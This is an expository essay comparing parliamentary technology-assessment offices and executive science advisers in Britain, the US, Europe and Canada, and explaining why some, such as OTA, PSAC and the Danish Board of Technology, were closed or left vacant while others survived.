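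### POST's size, board and current work

In 2000 Ian Gibson, who chaired the board, said that three people worked at POST and that he hoped for four or five. By 2008 it had three teams of two advisers each, and a manager for publications and events. Kumar and Cope attributed the growth to the Labour government's interest in science as a source of economic growth, and to a run of public controversies, including mad cow disease, genetically modified food and foot-and-mouth disease. POST had studied genetically modified food as early as 1994, five years before the subject came to dominate British politics, so it had work ready when members wanted to know about it.

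In 2012 POST had a director, six specialists and two assistants, and its direct costs were about £500,000. An attempt to cut its funding that year failed. It has since grown to 13 permanent staff, three of whom put academics in touch with Parliament.

In 2012 POST's board had ten MPs, four peers and four scientists or engineers from outside Parliament, according to EPTA. Bennett reports that its MPs and peers still reflect the balance of the parties, so the government's side gains seats when it wins an election, whereas OTA's board was split evenly between the parties whoever controlled Congress. Kumar and Cope wrote that government whips, who manage the governing party's MPs, appointed the MP who chaired POST's board. At OTA, a chairman's influence caused a crisis in 1977. POST has had no comparable scandal, perhaps because its briefings make no recommendations, so a chair would gain little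 by controlling them.

POST and the Commons Library are now part of a single research and information team, and POST's head is on the team's management board. The two services plan their work together, which makes the old complaint about duplication easier to handle. POST also does more than write briefings now. In the first half of 2025 it helped members and parliamentary staff reach outside experts more than 200 times. Eight academics, called thematic research leads, worked in Parliament three days a week while keeping their university jobs, and one covered AI. POST also offers rapid evidence assessments, which are quick reports that university researchers help produce from a search of academic databases.

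POST's recent publications on AI mostly deal with one use at a time. w4mp's *Are you making the most of POST* (2025), a guide for people who work for MPs, lists two articles on AI in mental healthcare, one on ethics and regulation and one on how services might deliver it. Science in Parliament (2026) lists an April article on police use of facial recognition and a June article on using AI to defend computer systems. According to that summer issue, POST was also recruiting seven new research leads, including one for AI, digital matters and technology. Members use this work, and three cited POST's research in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools.

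The staff use AI themselves. In 2024, POST consulted hundreds of experts to identify issues that Parliament might face over the next five years. Staff worked with an Open University academic to process the replies using an AI tool. Bennett says that without it they would not have had the resources for so large a consultation. They are also trying AI on interview notes and on summaries of longer briefings. For an office of 13 people, this could help more than one or two extra staff, but Bennett does not measure how much time these experiments saved.

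### Checking "neat and small"

Clark's account of OTA has the history backwards. OTA expanded quickly in its first years, but Congress responded by capping its staff, not by closing it, and by 1995 its inflation-adjusted budget had been falling for three years. If Congress had chosen which agency to close by size, the much larger GAO would have been the obvious choice.

POST has grown since 2000. Gibson's figure of three people may have covered only the advisers, but even so the research staff has more than doubled, to eight, and the growth has not put the office in danger.

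Low cost may still have protected POST indirectly, because shutting it down would have been a poor symbol of thrift. Closing either office would have saved a trivial amount, but members of Congress who wanted to look thrifty in 1995 could announce that they had eliminated OTA, an agency with its own name, director and line in a spending bill. MPs could have announced only that they had removed a small team from the Commons research service.

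Outside funding gives Parliament another reason to keep POST. Closing the office would save the salaries of 13 people but lose the work of about 30 doctoral students a year, whom Parliament does not pay. OTA also relied on outsiders, but Congress paid its contractors, so closing OTA saved that money too.

### An office that threatens nobody

POST may also have lasted because it cannot do anyone much harm. An American president often faces a Congress that may reject his programs, so an OTA report doubting that a missile shield would work could lose him votes he needed. A British prime minister normally leads the majority in the Commons, which seldom defeats its own government because of a four-page briefing. POST also gives no verdict for an opponent to quote. Civil servants warned Margaret Thatcher that a technology office would acquire its own political imperatives, but POST does not seem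 to have done so.

There is some truth in this. The government's minister spoke warmly in support of POST in 2000, which he would have been less likely to do if its briefings had led to the defeat of bills. But POST can also be useful to critics of the government. Bennett writes that committees quote it in their recommendations to strengthen their case to ministers. The nuclear study also covered a subject that ministers might have preferred not to discuss.

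Avoiding offense is also not enough by itself to keep an office open. OTA made its worst enemies over missile defense in the 1980s and survived them. It closed in 1995, when few people were angry with it and two of its old critics, Senators Hatch and Stevens, were trying to save it. An office that offends nobody may also have nobody willing to fight for it. The history of the Danish office shows how easily this can happen.

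### Other European designs

European parliaments tried several ways of organizing an advice office. The table gives the arrangements for the five main comparisons.

| Office | Form | Politicians' part in it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST, France | Committee of both chambers of parliament | Members lead it and direct its studies | Open |
| TAB, Germany | Research institute under a five-year contract | A parliamentary committee chooses subjects by consensus | Open, with a contract to August 2028 |
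| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Institute belonging to the Royal Academy of Sciences | Loose connection | Open |
| Danish Board of Technology | Public body with its own act and board | Parliament and government could propose subjects | Lost its state grant; became a private foundation in 2012 |
| Flemish institute | Institute attached to the Flemish Parliament | Parliament was its client | Closed around 2012 |

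### Denmark closes a cheap office

The Danish Board of Technology was famous among people who study technology assessment, mainly for its consensus conferences, the citizens' panels that Richard Sclove took as a model. Britain borrowed the method in 1994, when POST helped organize a national conference on genetically modified food. The Board's legal history resembled POST's. Denmark set up a temporary version in 1986 and replaced it with a permanent body under a 1995 act. The political scientists Norman Vig and Herbert Paschen, whom Ledgerwood cites, thought European offices typically went through three stages: founding, adapting in order to survive, and gaining permanent status after a good evaluation. The Danish Board closed even though it had gone through all three.

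It was also small. The state gave it 10.5 million kroner in 2011, or about €1.4 million. That was about the same in cash terms as in 1995, largely because of a deep cut in 2001.

On November 15, 2011, the Danish government and five other parties agreed how to divide the 2012 research reserve and to end the Board's grant. To carry this out, a bill in the Folketing (Denmark's parliament), *Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, repealed the 1995 act. Its sponsor also mentioned wanting to open up the field that the Board had covered. Denmark removed both the Board's funding and its law, whereas the US Congress stopped OTA's funding but left its law in place.

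The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told a parliamentary committee in written answers that all the parties had backed the agreement because they wanted more money for research, and that this had forced hard choices, including closing the Board (*Svar på L 79*, Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012). In another answer he refused to give the Board's successor a fixed state grant, because that would defeat the purpose. His answers show that the closure was deliberate, though some outsiders have since described it as a budgetary oversight.

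Three days after the agreement, the heads of the other European offices wrote to the president of the Folketing that they were "very surprised", and EPTA (2011) praised the Board's leading role in the field. *Nature* published an editorial on the subject that month. The parties did not change their minds, since the Board's reputation abroad did not help Danish politicians find money for research.

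Party hostility did not decide the matter either, since the parties that had lost office in October 2011 signed the agreement along with the new government. This limits how well the case fits Lewis's finding that American agencies are at greater risk when their opponents gain power. According to the Folketing's committee report, the committee that handled the bill welcomed the plan to continue the Board as a private, nonprofit foundation, provided parliament did not have to commit resources. *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (Folketinget, 2012) records that in September 2012 the committee agreed on a temporary arrangement for working with the foundation, partly so that Denmark could stay in the European network. Danish members apparently liked the Board, as many members of Congress had liked OTA, but they were not willing to fund it.

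Two features of the Board's design probably made this easier. The research ministry supervised it, so the politicians dividing up research money could treat its grant as part of the same pool. The Board's directors also chose its projects each year, after asking parliament, ministries, organizations and citizens for ideas. That kept the Board independent, but it also meant that closing it would not deprive a parliamentary committee of a study it had ordered.

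The Board's work and expertise survived in a new foundation, but the Folketing no longer had an office with a duty to advise it. According to EPTA, the foundation opened in June 2012, lived on project income and expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner, not far below the old grant. EPTA's *Organisational rules* shows that it remains a non-voting associate in the European network.

Clark could fairly reply that the Danish Board was small only in absolute terms. Denmark had about 5.6 million people, so the grant cost each of them about €0.25 a year, while OTA had cost each American about eight cents. POST was much cheaper than either, at less than a penny per person. This is consistent with a weaker claim, that an extremely cheap office is safer than a merely cheap one. But the Danish parties wanted the money for something else, and did not say that the Board cost too much for what it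 did. Cutting even a cheap office can be an easy way to find a little money.

The Flemish Parliament's institute closed at around the same time, and EPTA's current list of members includes no Flemish body. The closure is further evidence that being attached to a parliament does not protect an office from closure, but we cannot tell from the date alone whether the cause was cost, politics or disuse. An Italian parliamentary office had already dissolved in 2009, when its chairman left parliament. It had evidently depended on him, whereas POST had a succession of chairs from both main parties.

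### Members as authors, and an institute on contract

France's office, OPECST, is the clearest evidence that an office can make recommendations and still survive. The French parliament created it in 1983, after debates on nuclear power, space and cable television convinced members that they could not evaluate the government's decisions for themselves. OPECST is a committee of members from both chambers. Two of them, called rapporteurs, normally lead each study, and the office tries to pair a member of the majority with one from the opposition, a deputy with a senator, and a woman with a man. The rapporteurs can investigate state agencies, and they recommend policies. One of OPECST's initiatives led to a public body that oversees nuclear waste.

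OTA could not have made recommendations this way without giving up its claim to neutrality, because its own staff wrote the reports. In France, politicians sign the advice, so an opponent can attack the two rapporteurs without accusing civil servants of bias. OPECST also tends to keep to scientific and technical questions and leave social controversies to others. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, sees a drawback in this design because it lets politicians use science for their own purposes. But the design makes OPECST hard to abolish, since members would have to close a committee they run. OPECST held the presidency of the European network until January 2026, when Greece took over, according to TATuP, a journal on technology assessment.

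The German Bundestag took much longer to agree on an office. Members of the opposition first proposed one in 1973, a year after Congress created OTA. By 1989 a commission was offering three models. The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about 15 people inside the Bundestag, the Greens wanted a foundation, and the governing parties wanted to hire an outside institution. The governing parties had the votes to get their way, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*. The Bundestag signed a three-year trial contract with a research center in Karlsruhe in August 1990 and made the service permanent in 1993, on a motion that the Social Democrats now joined.

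The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has since worked under five-year contracts. The Bundestag puts each one out to tender, and the Karlsruhe institute has won them all, with various partners. The contract requires scientific independence and neutrality, and the institute's managers may not tell the head of TAB what to do, so that they cannot use the office to lobby for themselves.

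About every 18 months, committees and parties submit subjects, usually 40 to 50 in recent rounds. TAB's staff propose about 12 that they have the means to study, and the research committee must then agree on the list by consensus. Grunwald, who heads TAB, explains that in Germany the governing parties automatically have a majority on committees, so without this rule they could vote down every subject the opposition wanted. When the committee approves a finished report, it confirms only that TAB has done the work it was asked to do. The parties argue about the contents afterward.

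He credits the consensus rule with sparing TAB the party quarrels that damaged OTA. He has an interest in defending his office, but the comparison is reasonable. OTA's evenly divided board decided by majority, so Marjorie Holt could lose three arguments to Senator Kennedy, after which she resigned. Under the German rule she could have blocked a study that she thought Kennedy wanted for his own ends. Such a rule could have left OTA with only dull subjects, but the German parties have agreed to studies of autonomous weapons, nuclear fusion and climate engineering. TAB has also delivered unwelcome findings. Its study of a long power failure concluded that many people would die within the first days, and officials reviewed their disaster plans as a result. However, no party had staked its reputation on the old plans, as Reagan had on missile defense.

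Many experts expected TAB to fail quickly, but it has lasted 36 years, even though the Bundestag can end it simply by not renewing its contract. Grunwald thinks the expiry dates have kept the office adaptable. Its early reports often ran to several hundred pages, and in the last ten years it has added short formats for members who need information fast.

The Dutch Rathenau Institute is further from politics than any of the others. It belongs to the Royal Academy of Sciences, and Grunwald describes its tie to politics as rather loose. Yet it remains a full member of the European network, which gives that status only to offices that serve a parliament and have their own budget and secretariat. This counts against any theory that an office must be closely tied to its parliament to last.

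### Who would notice the loss

The surviving offices are designed quite differently. OPECST recommends policies, TAB sets out options and POST does neither. Politicians run the French office, while the Dutch one works at a distance from them. Legal backing doesn't explain survival either, since OTA and the Danish Board were both established by law, whereas TAB works under a contract that has to be renewed every five years.

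Most of the surviving offices differ from the closed ones in how many people in parliament would find their own work harder without them. French members would lose a committee with powers of investigation. Each party in the Bundestag has its own rapporteur for TAB and sees some of its chosen subjects on the list. If POST closed, British committees would lose the doctoral students who help with their inquiries, and the Commons Library would lose a partner that takes on subjects too complex for a quick answer. Danish members, by contrast, could wish their Board well when its public funding ended, because few of them relied on it for their own work.

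The Rathenau Institute is an exception, and so, to a lesser degree, is OTA, which worked for dozens of committees a year. OTA closed because a new majority wanted to cut one of Congress's own offices, and the people who would miss it did not have enough votes in both chambers to stop the closure. Having many users therefore makes an office safer, but a majority can still close it if it values the savings or the symbolism of the cut more than the office's work.

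POST has not had to face such a majority since it became permanent. TAB may come closer to facing one. After each election, 60 to 80 percent of its committee members are new and mostly unfamiliar with the office, so the staff have to introduce themselves and win trust again. After the 2025 election, the committee and the group of rapporteurs had to be formed again, and TAB covered two years in a single activity report. The committee approved the current contract unanimously in 2023, and Grunwald says that the rise of populist parties has harmed some offices elsewhere in Europe but not yet TAB. The contract expires at the end of August 2028, and the members elected in 2025 will decide what follows it.

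## Advisers who serve one leader

A science adviser to a president or prime minister has to satisfy only that leader, rather than several parties as the Bundestag's technology office does, and in return gets private access to the person making the decision. If she tells a prime minister in private that his plan for drone spraying is flawed, he can change it before anyone else hears of it. After a published report, he would have to defend the plan or back down in public.

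Private advice also leaves the adviser with little she can do if the leader ignores her. Parliament can't take up her warning because it doesn't know about it, and if she goes public, the leader will stop confiding in her and may replace her the same day. He may even say that his scientists have studied the plan, which would be true but misleading. *Advice and Dissent* describes this as the adviser's dilemma. If she refuses to take part, the government loses her advice, but if she stays, she may lend cover to a false claim. Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), the White House panel of outside scientists, faced this dilemma over missile defense and the supersonic transport (SST).

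### PSAC's rise and its first defeat

The idea of a presidential science adviser surfaced in 1950, under President Truman. Some scientists and the Pentagon's research board opposed it, according to a 1970s history in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Truman got only a low-profile committee inside the office that managed production for the Korean War.

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. About a month later, President Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and renamed it PSAC. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became its chairman and Eisenhower's full-time science adviser. Many members knew one another from wartime work on radar and nuclear weapons. The committee supervised panels that drew on several hundred more scientists.

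The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was most useful to a president as a check on his own departments. The first backers of the supersonic transport, for example, were the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force, all of which stood to gain from it. When the Army wanted to deploy an antimissile system, Eisenhower consulted PSAC and turned the Army down because the technology was inadequate. On the committee's advice, he also created a civilian post to supervise the armed forces' research, and gave it to Herbert York, a PSAC member.

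Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002), the memoir of an engineer who later advised Presidents Nixon and Ford, credits the White House scientists of those years with helping to create NASA and with improvements to missiles and spy satellites. Stever attributes their success partly to having few rivals for the president's attention, because Killian and his successor, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, were almost the only people in the White House working on national security. They also kept their disagreements private. In a 1972 Harvard Crimson interview, *Presidential advisors why so much secrecy*, Kistiakowsky recalled that PSAC's early battles with the Pentagon were as real as the later ones but took place entirely in secret.

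PSAC could also influence policy outside defense. After Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* alarmed the public about pesticides in 1962, President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to investigate. In May 1963 a PSAC panel called for ending the use of the most persistent pesticides, which the Agriculture Department had long promoted. Kennedy published the report. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, presents it as an example of the advisory system at its best.

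Under President Johnson the committee learned that access to the president guaranteed little. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, made a last attempt to talk Johnson out of deploying an antimissile system. He invited every past and current presidential science adviser and Pentagon research chief to tell the president what they thought. All but John Foster, then the Pentagon's research chief, explained why they opposed deployment.

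Johnson was not impressed. Important committees in Congress wanted the system, and Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make it a campaign issue. Four days after that threat, McNamara announced a light system against Chinese missiles. In the same speech he cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a heavier system against Soviet missiles, but did not mention that all of them except Foster had opposed the light one too. The advisers had done all they could in private, and the government had used their names to support a decision they thought wrong.

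### How Nixon ended PSAC

Several of the scientists then took their case to Congress and the public. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article on antimissile systems in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Garwin describes it in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. A year later a series of former advisers testified against the system, and one senator said he was "unable to find a former presidential Science Advisor" who favored deployment. Garwin also testified against the SST while still a member of PSAC, after the White House withheld his panel's report.

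These witnesses said they were speaking as private citizens. A president was bound to see it differently, since their authority came partly from having advised him or his predecessors. But Wiesner argued in the 1972 interview that the public fight had held spending on missile defense to a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion.

In the fall of 1972 the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) met to discuss how it could improve its relations with the president. Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation, arrived late and found the members leaving. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told him. Edward David, the science adviser, resigned on January 3, 1973. Nine days later George Shultz, the treasury secretary, told Stever that the White House Office of Science and Technology would close and that the foundation would take over many of its functions.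 Stever said the president would still need something like PSAC, but Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, told him there would be no such body.

Nixon announced the reorganization on January 26. Congress had 60 days to object and did nothing. One congressman told Stever, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants." It had created OTA only three months earlier, so members of Congress may have cared less about whom the president consulted.

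Stever thinks it is too simple to explain the abolition as revenge for the public dissent, as many people did. By his account, the decline began under Kennedy, when McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, enlarged his staff and took over the subjects on which PSAC had built its reputation. That left the scientists with questions such as car emissions, on which the evidence was less clear and the economic stakes were wider. Johnson and his aides lost confidence in them as the Vietnam War continued. Nixon's plan also abolished two other White House bodies, one for space and one for emergencies, which suggests that he wanted a smaller White House as well as less dissent.

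Yet Nixon reassigned the science office's work but not that of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Stever writes that the White House hated even the name PSAC. He later urged Ford, then vice president, to revive both the office and the committee. Ford agreed only to the office, because he knew about the political trouble that had ended PSAC. The committee's loss of influence over ten years probably made it easy to abolish, and the public dissent explains why even a friendly successor did not want it back.

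### What the 1976 act protects

After the reorganization, Stever was both science adviser and head of the National Science Foundation. Critics doubted that anyone could do both jobs well, and at first he had to send his advice through Shultz. He came to think that his distance from the president had one advantage, since it kept science away from the Watergate scandal.

Nixon resigned in August 1974, and within days Ford told Stever that he wanted Congress to restore the White House office by law, so that no later president could dismiss it as Nixon had. Scientists were pressing for the same thing. That month the president of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to Ford's counsel that most people who had studied the existing arrangements thought they were insufficient.

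The act creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took almost two years because Congress and the White House disagreed about who would control the office. The Senate first passed Edward Kennedy's bill for a three-member council. The House preferred Ford's plan for a single director, but required the Senate to confirm the director. Kennedy then proposed letting the director set funding levels for federal science programs and requiring the president to give reasons for rejecting them. Stever and other senior officials objected that this would put the director above the president, and Kennedy eventually gave way. Ford signed the act on May 11, 1976.

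The 1976 act that created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made the office harder for a president to abolish. In 1973 the president's plan to abolish its predecessor took effect because Congress did not reject it within 60 days. To abolish OSTP, a president must persuade Congress to repeal the law. The act also sets the director's duties, which include advising on federal agencies' research budgets, and allows up to four associate directors, who, like the director, need Senate confirmation.

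The president decides almost everything that makes an adviser influential. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress cannot compel a president to make the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy an assistant to the president, the rank that brings closer access. Presidents Clinton and Obama gave their directors that title, and George W. Bush did not. The president also decides whether the director sits in the cabinet, and none did until President Biden raised the post to that level in 2021. The director has no direct authority over the agencies or the White House budget office. A president can also leave posts in the office empty. Obama had four associate directors, and in 2019 Trump had one.

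Congress also gained some power over the adviser because it funds the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It cut OSTP's funding by 32 percent for fiscal year 2012, after Representative Frank Wolf quarreled with the office over its dealings with China. Eisenhower's advisers did not face this risk, but they also had no law protecting them.

### The British civil service post

No law establishes the post of UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Labour prime minister Harold Wilson gave it to the zoologist Solly Zuckerman in 1964. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* dates the appointment to 1966, probably because Zuckerman was also the defense ministry's adviser until then. None of the more than a dozen prime ministers who have held office since 1964 has abolished the post.

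The British post has lasted partly because the adviser is a civil servant. When an American president leaves, his advisers normally resign, and Nixon used that custom to empty the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). British civil servants stay on when the government changes, so a new prime minister inherits an adviser and has to act to remove one. The adviser also reports to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, so someone else still has a use for the post if the prime minister loses interest.

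The adviser also has work that continues whether or not the prime minister asks for advice. The Government Office for Science supports the adviser with studies of long-term questions and rapid assessments of new technologies. Most ministries have their own chief scientific adviser, as do the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments and bodies such as the Met Office, the weather service. These advisers meet every week, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser helps recruit them and sets their objectives. Some come from universities for a few years. The foreign ministry says its adviser, John Edmunds, is on loan from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser also heads a profession of about 11,000 government scientists and engineers.

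The network of departmental advisers makes the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's post harder to abolish, because somebody would still have to run the weekly meetings and settle problems that cross departments. The network also supplies replacements. Chris Whitty, who had been a departmental adviser, filled in while the post was vacant in 2017 and 2018, and Angela McLean was the defense ministry's adviser before she took the post in April 2023.

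The British design also changes the adviser's job. John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". A prime minister has less reason for a personal quarrel with an adviser who passes on other people's findings than with one who argues for her own policy.

In 2009 David Nutt, an outside scientist who chaired the UK government's advisory council on drugs, said publicly that cannabis did less harm than alcohol or tobacco. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him, saying that an adviser could not also campaign against government policy. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, publicly agreed with Nutt about the scientific evidence and kept his job for more than three years afterwards. An act of Parliament protected the council, which continued, but not its chair. No act protected Beddington, but he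 had confined himself to the evidence, and dismissing him would have disrupted the whole network of departmental scientific advisers.

The post has survived partly because it is weak. A prime minister who dislikes the advice can ignore it without consequence, since the adviser does not campaign and much of what she says stays private. The post's long life is therefore poor evidence of its influence. The adviser's access to the prime minister has varied with events. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among farm animals, David King saw the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks, a level of access that no law could have arranged.

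McLean still holds the post, and has served under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Burnham's government broke up the science department in July 2026, and the Government Office for Science became part of the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This is the office's third parent department since the start of 2023. The office's *About us* page describes the arrangement as administrative and the office as operationally independent. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists where many functions would go but does not name the office, so ministers apparently did not see its move as a change of policy.

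The move may still matter, because other people around the adviser lost influence. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported in September that the official remit of the House of Commons science committee would shrink to the Government Office for Science alone, as it had been before 2023. Burnham also cut the number of cabinet committees, leaving none with a specific brief for science or technology. McLean therefore has a parliamentary committee focused almost entirely on her office, but no regular ministerial meeting on her subject. The prime minister will also have a separate adviser on AI, much as an American president may appoint advisers alongside the director of OSTP.

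The advice has continued. McLean co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology, a group of outside experts that advises the prime minister. Civil Service World's *Burnham advised to create cross-government chemicals taskforce* (2026) reported that the council wrote to Burnham in August 2026, a few weeks after the reorganization, to propose a taskforce on the chemical industry because responsibility for it was "fragmented across departmental agendas".

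### Brussels and Ottawa

The European Commission, the EU's executive, copied the British title of chief scientific adviser without the network that supports it. Its president, José Manuel Barroso, chose Anne Glover, a biologist who had held the same title in Scotland, and she started in January 2012. She worked from an in-house policy bureau that served Barroso and advised him in confidence. In public she defended genetically modified crops, saying no evidence showed they were more dangerous than conventional ones.

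In July 2014 nine campaign groups, including Greenpeace, asked the incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, not to appoint a successor to Glover. They argued that the post gave one person too much influence, that outsiders could not see her advice, and that her statements on modified crops were one-sided. Dozens of scientific organizations wrote to defend the post. That November Glover told colleagues that the post no longer existed.

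The Commission said that Glover's appointment had ended with Barroso's term, that Juncker was replacing the bureau she worked from, and that he had not yet decided how to obtain scientific advice. Her supporters believed that he had given in to the campaigners. The timing fits both accounts, because a president with no interest in his predecessor's adviser would have done the same thing at the same time. The Commission then had no chief adviser of any kind for about a year, until it appointed a group of seven scientists in 2015. The group publishes its opinions and draws on evidence that Europe's academies collect, which addressed two of the campaigners' complaints. It continued after Juncker left office.

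Canada's post was similar. Paul Martin, the Liberal prime minister, made the chemist Arthur Carty his national science adviser in 2004. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006, moved Carty's office away from the center of government into the industry department, and closed it in 2008. The government said that Carty was retiring and that a new council on science, technology and innovation, which it had set up the year before, would provide the advice. Critics answered that Carty's retirement was a reason to find a successor, and that the government had cut the adviser off from the prime minister long before it closed the office. The move to the industry department supports the critics, because it had already made the post less useful.

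Justin Trudeau's Liberals had promised to restore the post, and in September 2017 they appointed Mona Nemer, a heart researcher, as chief science advisor. She reported to both the prime minister and the science minister. Her mandate included helping government scientists speak freely about their work, after Harper's government had restricted them from doing so. Like Carty's post, hers was not created by an act of Parliament, so a later government could end it just as easily.

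Glover and Carty each took office under an earlier leader, and the new leader who ended the post had no obligation to them. Neither had quarreled with that leader in public. Britain avoids this danger by making its adviser part of the permanent civil service, and the Commission and Canada could have done the same.

### One adviser or a committee

Leaders who abolish a single adviser tend to praise advice from a group, and those who abolish a group tend to praise the single adviser. Harper and Juncker each replaced one adviser with a group, while Nixon replaced a committee and a staff with one official who already had a full-time job. The form of the old arrangement is unlikely to have been the main problem in all three cases, although single advisers and groups do work differently.

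A single adviser is faster than a panel. King could answer the prime minister's questions every day during an epidemic, whereas PSAC's pesticide panel took more than eight months. For a hard question with no deadline, a panel's report is usually better, because its members check one another and cover more subjects. Several British advisers in a row came from medical science, and none of them could judge a reactor or a satellite without help. A good adviser makes up for this by knowing whom to ask, which is most of what Beddington meant by a conduit.

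Committees forget advice more easily than a permanent office does. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* describes a panel whose advice on the supersonic transport nobody remembered by the time the government had to choose the plane's engines. The panel had dispersed, and no one had the job of raising the point again. A single adviser with no staff has the same weakness whenever the post changes hands. Britain's combination of one adviser, a standing office and an outside council covers most of these gaps, but it needs more people and money than a leader with only a passing interest in science is likely to provide.

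A group of advisers is harder to discredit than a single adviser. Campaigners against Glover could quote her own opinions on genetically modified crops, but a joint opinion from seven scientists gives critics less to attack. However, each extra member is another person who may later speak out. PSAC's former members and consultants gave Nixon far more trouble than a single retired adviser could have.

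A leader can easily remove either form, by declining to replace one adviser or by dismissing a whole committee without criticizing anyone on it. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration dismissed the entire board that advised the State Department on the technical side of arms control, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*. The board's chairman was Garwin, who 32 years earlier had told Nixon to cancel the SST contracts.

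## Posts that exist but stand empty

In February 2023 one of the six policy teams in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was called "U.S. Chief Technology Officer", but nobody held that title. According to Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, all of the office's associate director posts were vacant, including the one that can go to the US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO), and deputies ran the teams. Harper's and Juncker's officials had to give reasons when the two leaders ended their advisers' posts, but President Biden had never nominated a CTO, so he had nothing to announce.

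A post can stay empty because the president nominates nobody or because the Senate is slow to vote on the nominee. Meanwhile, a deputy can do the work without Senate approval, or the president can give the subject to another adviser. The longer either arrangement lasts, the less reason anyone has to fill the post.

### The US CTO since 2009

President Obama gave Aneesh Chopra the new title of chief technology officer (CTO) in 2009. Chopra needed a Senate vote because he was also an associate director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). His successors, Todd Park and Megan Smith, were not associate directors and took office without a vote. Their place in the White House was unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service, John Holdren, then OSTP's director, told a House committee in March 2014 that the CTO did not report to him.

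On January 6, 2017, two weeks before Obama left office, a new law authorized the president to make one of OSTP's associate directors the CTO. The law gave the post a statutory basis, but anyone appointed under the law needed Senate approval. The dates of the gaps below come from the Wikipedia article *Chief Technology Officer of the United States*.

| Period | Holder | How the post was filled or covered |
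|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | Aneesh Chopra | Senate vote, as associate director |
| 2012–2014 | Todd Park | President's choice, no Senate vote |
| 2014–January 2017 | Megan Smith | President's choice, no Senate vote |
| January 2017–August 2019 | Nobody | Michael Kratsios did the work as deputy |
| August 2019–January 2021 | Michael Kratsios | Senate vote |
| January 2021–January 2026 | Nobody | Under Biden, Alexander Macgillivray and Deirdre Mulligan served as principal deputies |
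| Since January 2026 | Ethan Klein | Senate vote in December 2025 |

In the nearly ten years since Congress put the post into law, it has had a confirmed holder for less than two and a half. The gaps came mostly from the lack of a nominee rather than from delay in the Senate. Of the roughly 89 months without a confirmed holder, the Senate had a nominee to consider for only about 13. Trump nominated Kratsios in April 2019, more than two years into the first gap, and the Senate confirmed him four months later. During the second gap there was no nominee for more than four years, until Trump chose Klein in March 2025, according to Nextgov.

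Klein's nomination spent nine months in the Senate, which still seems long for a post that few people were contesting. He signed his ethics agreement on May 20, according to the Office of Government Ethics (2025). Congress.wiki's *Ethan Klein to Be Associate Director*, an unofficial copy of the Senate record, lists no hearing. FedScoop's *Trump’s chief technology officer Ethan Klein confirmed by Senate* reports that the Senate approved him in a batch of nominees by 53 votes to 43, with only Republicans in favor. The Republicans had changed the chamber's rules that autumn to confirm many people at once. Because the vote covered a large batch and split along party lines, it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Klein or his post.

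### Why the president need not fill it

According to *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023), Congress wrote that there "shall be" an OSTP director, but only that the president "is authorized" to appoint associate directors and to make one of them CTO. A president can therefore legally leave the associate director posts empty.

The law also gives the CTO no duties. Associate directors do whatever OSTP's director assigns them, and the director can assign the same work to someone else. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits how long an acting official can fill a Senate-confirmed post, usually to 210 days. But a principal deputy who runs the technology team under her own title is not formally the acting CTO, so the limit does not force the president to nominate anyone.

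Congress could rewrite the law to require a fixed number of associate directors, but Blevins and Roan point out that a president might still not nominate any. The best evidence for this is the director's post, which has gone without a nominee even though Congress requires it.

### OSTP without a director

Holdren left in January 2017. Trump took about eighteen months to nominate a successor, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, and the Senate did not confirm him until January 2019. Ted Wackler, a career official who had been the office's deputy chief of staff, led it in the meantime.

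The White House went on creating and extending councils without filling all their seats. In May 2017 Trump set up the American Technology Council, a group of senior officials, and gave seats to OSTP's director and the CTO when both posts were vacant. He also extended the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the panel of outside experts, but had appointed nobody to it by May 2019. Its budget for that fiscal year was $25,000. The panel again had no members at the start of his second term. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names the first members in March 2026, fourteen months after he returned to office.

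The director's post was empty for a shorter time under Biden. Eric Lander resigned in February 2022 after an investigation into his treatment of staff. Biden split the job between Alondra Nelson, who performed the director's duties, and Francis Collins, who acted as science adviser, until the Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar that September.

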